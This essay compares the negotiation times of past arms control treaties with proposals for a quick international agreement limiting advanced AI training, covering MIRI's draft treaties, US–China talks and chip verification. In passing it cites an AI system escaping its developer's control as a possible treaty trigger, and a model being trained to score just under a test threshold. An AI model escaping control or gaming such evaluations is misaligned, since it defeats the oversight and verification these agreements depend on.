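Talks that have been stuck for years sometimes succeed soon after a political upheaval. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that governments become more likely to sign an arms control agreement when a new leader or unrest in the other country makes them less sure what that country will do. The book draws on a catalogue of about 225 such agreements since 1713.

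A government can become more willing to sign a treaty when it becomes less certain how its rival will behave. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat sees no point in a treaty, but if a new leader takes over and that estimate falls towards 50%, a treaty with strict inspections may be worth the risk. A government that used to trust its rival informally wants the understanding in writing, with some exchange of information, once it begins to have doubts.

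The INF Treaty is an example of the first kind. In September 1987, with the talks stalled, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty three months later, and it required inspections that neither had previously accepted.

Statistical evidence also supports this. In an earlier dissertation with the same title, Vaynman (2014) analysed agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that political volatility made an agreement more likely, even after controlling for other causes.

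But upheaval can also end or delay a deal. A new American administration rejected the draft protocol on biological weapons in 2001, about six months after taking office. The collapse of the Soviet Union delayed START I after both sides had signed it. Vaynman's theory explains when rivals become willing to accept the risk of a treaty, but it explains less about what happens to the treaty afterwards.

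### The ratification gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used data on 128 agreements to study the ratification gap, the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it. The gap was 28% for the ban on nuclear weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty had the most signatories that had not ratified it, with 33 in their data, although UN records now show only 25.

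The study found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether an agreement had two parties or many. Agreements with more verification even had slightly smaller gaps. The study suggests that domestic politics is a more likely cause, but it bases this on earlier research and individual cases because its data cannot test the idea.

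The finding is a good reason to be cautious about blaming slow ratification on strict inspections, but it is weak evidence. The team did the work at a two-day event and measured how intrusive verification was by counting mechanisms. They also recorded a 100% gap for the 2015 Iran deal, which nobody meant to ratify. The lack of a significant correlation does not show that design has no effect.

They also did not test the design choice that seems to matter most for entry into force, which is whose ratifications a treaty needs. The landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 states and entered into force in 17 months, while the comprehensive test ban is still not in force because particular states have not ratified it.

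American domestic politics can also affect what a president must do to get a treaty ratified. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) argues that presidents with a reputation as doves have less credibility when they call for arms reductions, but can make up for this by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. Kennedy similarly bargained with his military chiefs over the partial test ban.

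### Whether deadlines produce weaker treaties

If negotiators are holding out for better terms, a deadline they believe in should make them settle sooner. According to Fearon, the deadlines that negotiators set for themselves in world trade talks were largely useless. In the Kennedy Round, governments made their main concessions only in May 1967, just before the American president's authority from Congress to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, they let congressional deadlines pass three times, perhaps partly because Congress could grant extensions.

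Time pressure that produces an agreement may also make it less durable. In *Time to Agree* (2011), Marco Pinfari compared 68 episodes of negotiation in territorial conflicts since the Cold War. Strong time pressure was sometimes associated with broad agreements, but only little or no pressure was associated with durable ones. The harm was greatest when the talks were complex and covered many issues. According to Bearce and colleagues, a finite-duration clause may likewise shorten the talks but make the agreement less durable.

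It is unclear how far Pinfari's result applies to arms control talks. The parties to a territorial conflict may be fighting while they negotiate. Their settlement has to resolve disputes that can restart the war, whereas most arms treaties have a narrower purpose.

The arms treaties show no obvious link between quick drafting and early collapse. The final round of talks on the partial test ban took ten days, and the treaty is still in force 63 years later. The nuclear accident convention has lasted 40 years. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate and lasted 31. Negotiators who worked quickly did usually leave something out of the treaty, such as a ban on underground tests in 1963 or inspections in 2002.

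## Proposals for faster agreements on advanced AI

The finished arms treaties took a median of about two and a half years to negotiate, usually after a longer wait for talks to begin. AI changes a great deal in that time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the factor at about six. Over two and a half years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 16 on the first estimate and 88 on the second.

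The leading countries are also close together. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. A lead can also shrink quickly, because the fastest builders have built large AI data centres in about four months.

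A technical limit that negotiators set at the start of talks could therefore be out of date before anyone signed the agreement. Negotiators would need a quick way to update the agreement as well as to reach it.

### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. It set up a committee to study the idea in 2019, began negotiations in 2022 and adopted the text in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed that September. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

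Two years is fairly quick, but the negotiators avoided the subjects that slow down arms talks. The treaty is a framework convention that sets general duties to protect human rights and democracy when using AI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects national security.

Governments at the United Nations promised in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly settled the terms of both in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, and the Assembly scheduled the first two dialogue meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules.

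The United States and China decided in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Later in 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

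*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the two governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first meeting took place in September. Expectations were low, and one analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought the delegations might try to agree on which models count as "frontier", or most advanced.

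After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

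Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

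Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless both sides have agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but took almost nine more years to agree on limits for strategic weapons.

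### Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI's other draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

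Both drafts ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ beforehand. The upper limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. Because people could also improve existing models, the drafts ban further training of those above 10²³ operations.

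Under the drafts, owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafts also restrict research into making AI more capable, because better methods would otherwise undermine the limits on computation.

The main difference between them is who decides:

| | Draft agreement of 2025 | Annotated treaty |
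|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Council decisions | By consensus | Mostly by majority vote |
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can take longer |
| Emergency changes to limits | The agency's head can make them for 30 days | The same |
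| Changes to the main text | Both council members must agree | No party may object |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | 12 months |

In both drafts, a technical agency proposes changes to definitions and inspection methods, and the council oversees it. The agency's head can act alone if waiting would create a security risk. For example, if researchers found a way to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, the head could lower the limit on training computation the same day. The head can also change which research is prohibited and how large a group of chips must be to require monitoring.

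The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under the 2025 draft, either the United States or China could therefore cancel a tighter limit by withholding its consent. The delegated power would save time at the start of an emergency, but a lasting change would still require the two rivals to agree.

Under the annotated treaty, the council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then votes. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could change the global training limit even if the United States and China both objected. This procedure is quick, but neither country is likely to accept it.

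#### The 90-day rule

The annotated treaty also has a rule that counts silence as consent. Under Article XIV, any party can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties must support considering it. If the council then recommends the change, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

MIRI based this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out the vote that can override an objection. When Russia objected to the listing of Novichoks, the convention's annual conference could still adopt it by vote. Under the MIRI draft, one objection would defeat the change. The article also does not make clear whether the 90-day rule covers every amendment or only technical ones, as the convention's does.

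The rule would matter less than it seems, because a council majority can change most technical definitions without it. Every party would still have to accept changes to an article's purpose or to the voting procedures.

Under the 2025 draft, which has no 90-day rule, the council circulates an amendment to all parties, but only the council members have to agree to it. A country that joined later without a council seat would therefore be accepting whatever the United States and China decided in future. It could leave, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After it left, other parties could attack its AI facilities as a last resort if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

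### How an AI agreement would end

MIRI's drafts have no end date, and the council would lift the restrictions once it considered AI development safe. Finke thinks disagreement over when to relax the rules could keep governments from agreeing to any. He looked at eight earlier agreements, including START I, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none had specific criteria for ending once it achieved its aim. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

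Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. A long period without AI accidents is weak evidence that AI is safe, because the restrictions may have prevented them. Somebody who wanted to keep the restrictions could also cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge progress on safety directly, but governments might not accept its judgement.

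His solution is to put off the question. The limits would take effect at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on its proposal, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose four months because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in that time.

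This would let governments start without first agreeing on how safe is safe enough. But any extension would also need agreement, so a party that wanted to end the limits could reject every proposed condition and wait for them to expire. Four months' notice would also leave the others too little time to negotiate a replacement. The year's notice MIRI proposes would give them more time, though a government that feared losing an AI race might ignore either notice period.

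### Other ways to save time

#### A framework convention with later protocols

Governments could agree on general duties now and add limits in later protocols. This would help when negotiators are stuck on technical details or do not yet know enough to choose a limit.

The usual model for a framework convention followed by protocols is the ozone agreements. Governments began negotiating the convention in January 1982, adopted it in March 1985, and agreed on the Montreal Protocol's binding limits two and a half years later. Other framework conventions have moved more slowly. The climate convention dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding emission targets did not take effect until 2005. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also works through protocols, and its parties have spent 13 years discussing one on autonomous weapons.

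A framework can make the first agreement quicker, but it leaves the main dispute for later. Finke notes that AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so he would put the restrictions first.

#### Starting with a few leading states

If an agreement initially required only the United States and China, no other government could block the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union settled most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before other countries joined. Willing states negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions quickly because they went ahead without the others.

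Neither precedent fits AI well. An AI limit would need the two leading developers to take part, whereas the landmine treaty could work without the largest military powers. Keeping the group small also does not settle disputes between its members, as the nine years of START I talks showed.

The United States and China would have limited time to bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, developers elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join in return for security and access to AI, and propose export controls and sanctions against those that refuse.

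#### Short renewable terms

In Fearon's model, each side gains less by holding out when the agreement is shorter. The statistics on end dates are consistent with this but can't prove it.

Temporary limits seem more useful for AI than for missiles. Neither government knows who will be ahead in five years, so both may find permanent terms especially risky. But developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the last year buying chips and preparing to train larger models. A government could also let the limits lapse, as the United States did with New START. Renewing the limits automatically unless a party objected would reduce that danger and still allow the parties to renegotiate.

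#### Agreements triggered by set events

Governments could negotiate limits in advance that would take effect only after a specified event, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. They might find it easier to accept limits that they hoped would never apply. If the event happened, they would not have to start negotiations from scratch.

The 1936 London naval treaty limited the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but included a trigger that would raise the limit to 16 inches if any power that had signed the earlier Washington treaty failed to accept the new one by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit went up. The trigger worked, but countries had every reason to accept the higher limit because it loosened a restriction on them. The 1986 nuclear accident convention is better evidence that preparation saves time in an emergency, because experts had published voluntary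 guidelines the year before Chernobyl.

A trigger for AI must also be an event that rivals can confirm. Everybody could agree that Japan had not accepted a treaty, but an incident inside a company's computers would be much easier to deny. Schwab, who has studied trigger mechanisms in agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, says AI cannot be adequately inspected by physical means. A measurable trigger, such as a model's score on an agreed test, would be clearer, but developers might train a model to score just below the threshold.

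#### Verification research before talks begin

Scientists could solve some monitoring problems before governments are willing to negotiate, as seismologists did for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. The disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group of seismologists in 1976, and they tested a worldwide monitoring network over the next two decades. Partly because of this work, negotiators were able to write the treaty, with its elaborate verification system, in under three years. But similar expert work on biological weapons did not stop the United States from rejecting the protocol that followed.

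Much of the work remains to be done for AI. Scher and colleagues call for trial inspections and for chips that can report their location and the type of work they are doing. Remote checks are still at an early stage, so their draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Under the annotated treaty, governments would have 120 days after entry into force to find and register every group of chips above the limit, so they would save time by starting the inventory now. This research seems the most useful of the six proposals to begin immediately, because rivals do not have to agree on anything first.

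#### AI tools for negotiators

AI could translate drafts, compare hundreds of amendments and suggest compromise wording. This would help most with drafting, especially for small delegations with few lawyers. Delegates to the biological weapons talks, who ran out of time in December 2025, might have got further with such tools.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model write compromise statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But the participants could change their minds freely, whereas diplomats need permission from their governments. A better compromise text would not have helped in November 2026, when Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations on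 autonomous weapons. A government might also refuse to tell an AI system its real bottom line, particularly if a company in a rival country had built the system.

### A forecast of about four years

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on safety rules for training advanced AI. He counted from the point when both political leaders and the public are alarmed enough about extreme risks from AI to make drastic measures possible. He expected a signed agreement to take about four years, with a 90% chance that it would take between two and eight.

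Guest began with averages for five groups of past agreements:

| Group | Weight | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet or Russian agreements on strategic weapons | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements covering key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
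| Those that a great power proposed and that concerned security | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. He lowered it slightly, mainly because frightened governments would want to move quickly. Without the inspection agreements, the average would be about 3.3 years. The figure for those agreements includes the time until entry into force, not just negotiations.

The forecast applies only if the United States and China negotiate seriously. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, even after a shared alarm and a determined campaign for an agreement. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow.

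He also assumed that only months would pass between the alarm and the talks. That gap was the longest delay for most of the arms treaties, but emergencies have shortened it. Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty less than a year after national leaders called for one, but they still have not finished its central bargain. An AI emergency might likewise start talks quickly without making the hardest terms easier to settle.

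Since 2023 the two governments have met to discuss AI and agreed on a channel for incidents, but they have not begun to negotiate limits on training. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the American government is not alarmed in the way Guest had in mind. If it had become so at the September 2026 talks, his forecast would put an agreement in about 2030, with a likely range of 2028 to 2034. If computing efficiency kept improving threefold a year, developers in 2030 could match a given model with about one eightieth of the computation needed in 2026.

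### Agreeing before interests align

Critics can fairly say that no procedure will help while the leading governments prefer to compete. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop AI development. A treaty both signed reluctantly might be vague, or might collapse when one saw an advantage in leaving.

In reply, MIRI proposes preparing a text for when leaders change their minds, and taking smaller steps until then. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path in which the two countries would start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then tell each other about major training runs beforehand, and later test inspections and negotiate limits. A Chinese expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* also calls a sweeping framework unrealistic,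 and prefers narrow subjects such as safety tests and joint exercises.

Small steps have helped before. Inspections under the INF Treaty, for example, made the START I inspections easier to negotiate. But small steps can also reduce the pressure for larger ones, as the partial test ban did. An AI hotline could let leaders claim they had dealt with a danger when they had only agreed to discuss it.

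### Counting chips and checking software

Large groups of AI chips are fairly easy to find, and in some respects the data centres that hold them are not much harder to count than missile silos. A site with more than 10,000 H100s is usually a big building with its own electrical substation, and it gives off a lot of heat, so satellites can detect it. Only a few companies make the chips, and their sales records show who bought them.

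It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, much as a missile in a silo could carry one warhead or several. An inspector would need to look at code and data, which might reveal commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their draft would require inspectors to examine the material on site and forbid them to take any data away.

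Better software also complicates monitoring, because it reduces the computation needed for a dangerous model. If that amount fell to a third each year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to keep the same level of safety. The limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, which is as long as a typical arms negotiation takes.

MIRI proposes restricting the research that produces these improvements. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers could reveal secret work. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a research team needs far less equipment than a missile factory and can send its results by email. The draft also underestimates how much this research contributes to the problem. It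 attributes recent advances mainly to more computation, but Jared Kaplan of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most in recent years.

Monitoring AI chips could still make a large secret project difficult and expensive. Governments might accept that if they feared AI enough, though monitoring would be unlikely to give them the lasting confidence that satellites gave them about missile silos.

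### Power for a few states or experts

Rules that can change in a day give a lot of power to whoever changes them. Under the 2025 draft, the agency's head could make a company's training run illegal overnight, and two governments could rewrite the treaty for everyone else. Countries outside the council would have good reason to worry that the United States and China would protect their own industries.

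According to the notes to the annotated treaty, leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, but the experts may not trust politicians to settle technical questions or keep up with the technology. The 30-day limit is a partial safeguard, because an official's mistake would expire unless governments approved it, but the limit does not protect countries without a seat on the council.

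The notes also suggest choosing the procedure for each decision by how much it matters and how quickly the technology might change. Experts could update the definition of an AI chip by themselves, while a lower training limit would need broader approval. That seems better than giving one official or two governments the same power over everything. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly has separate procedures for technical changes and full amendments. Negotiators would still have to decide which changes were merely technical, which would be difficult for AI because a single number, the training limit, determines which models companies may build.
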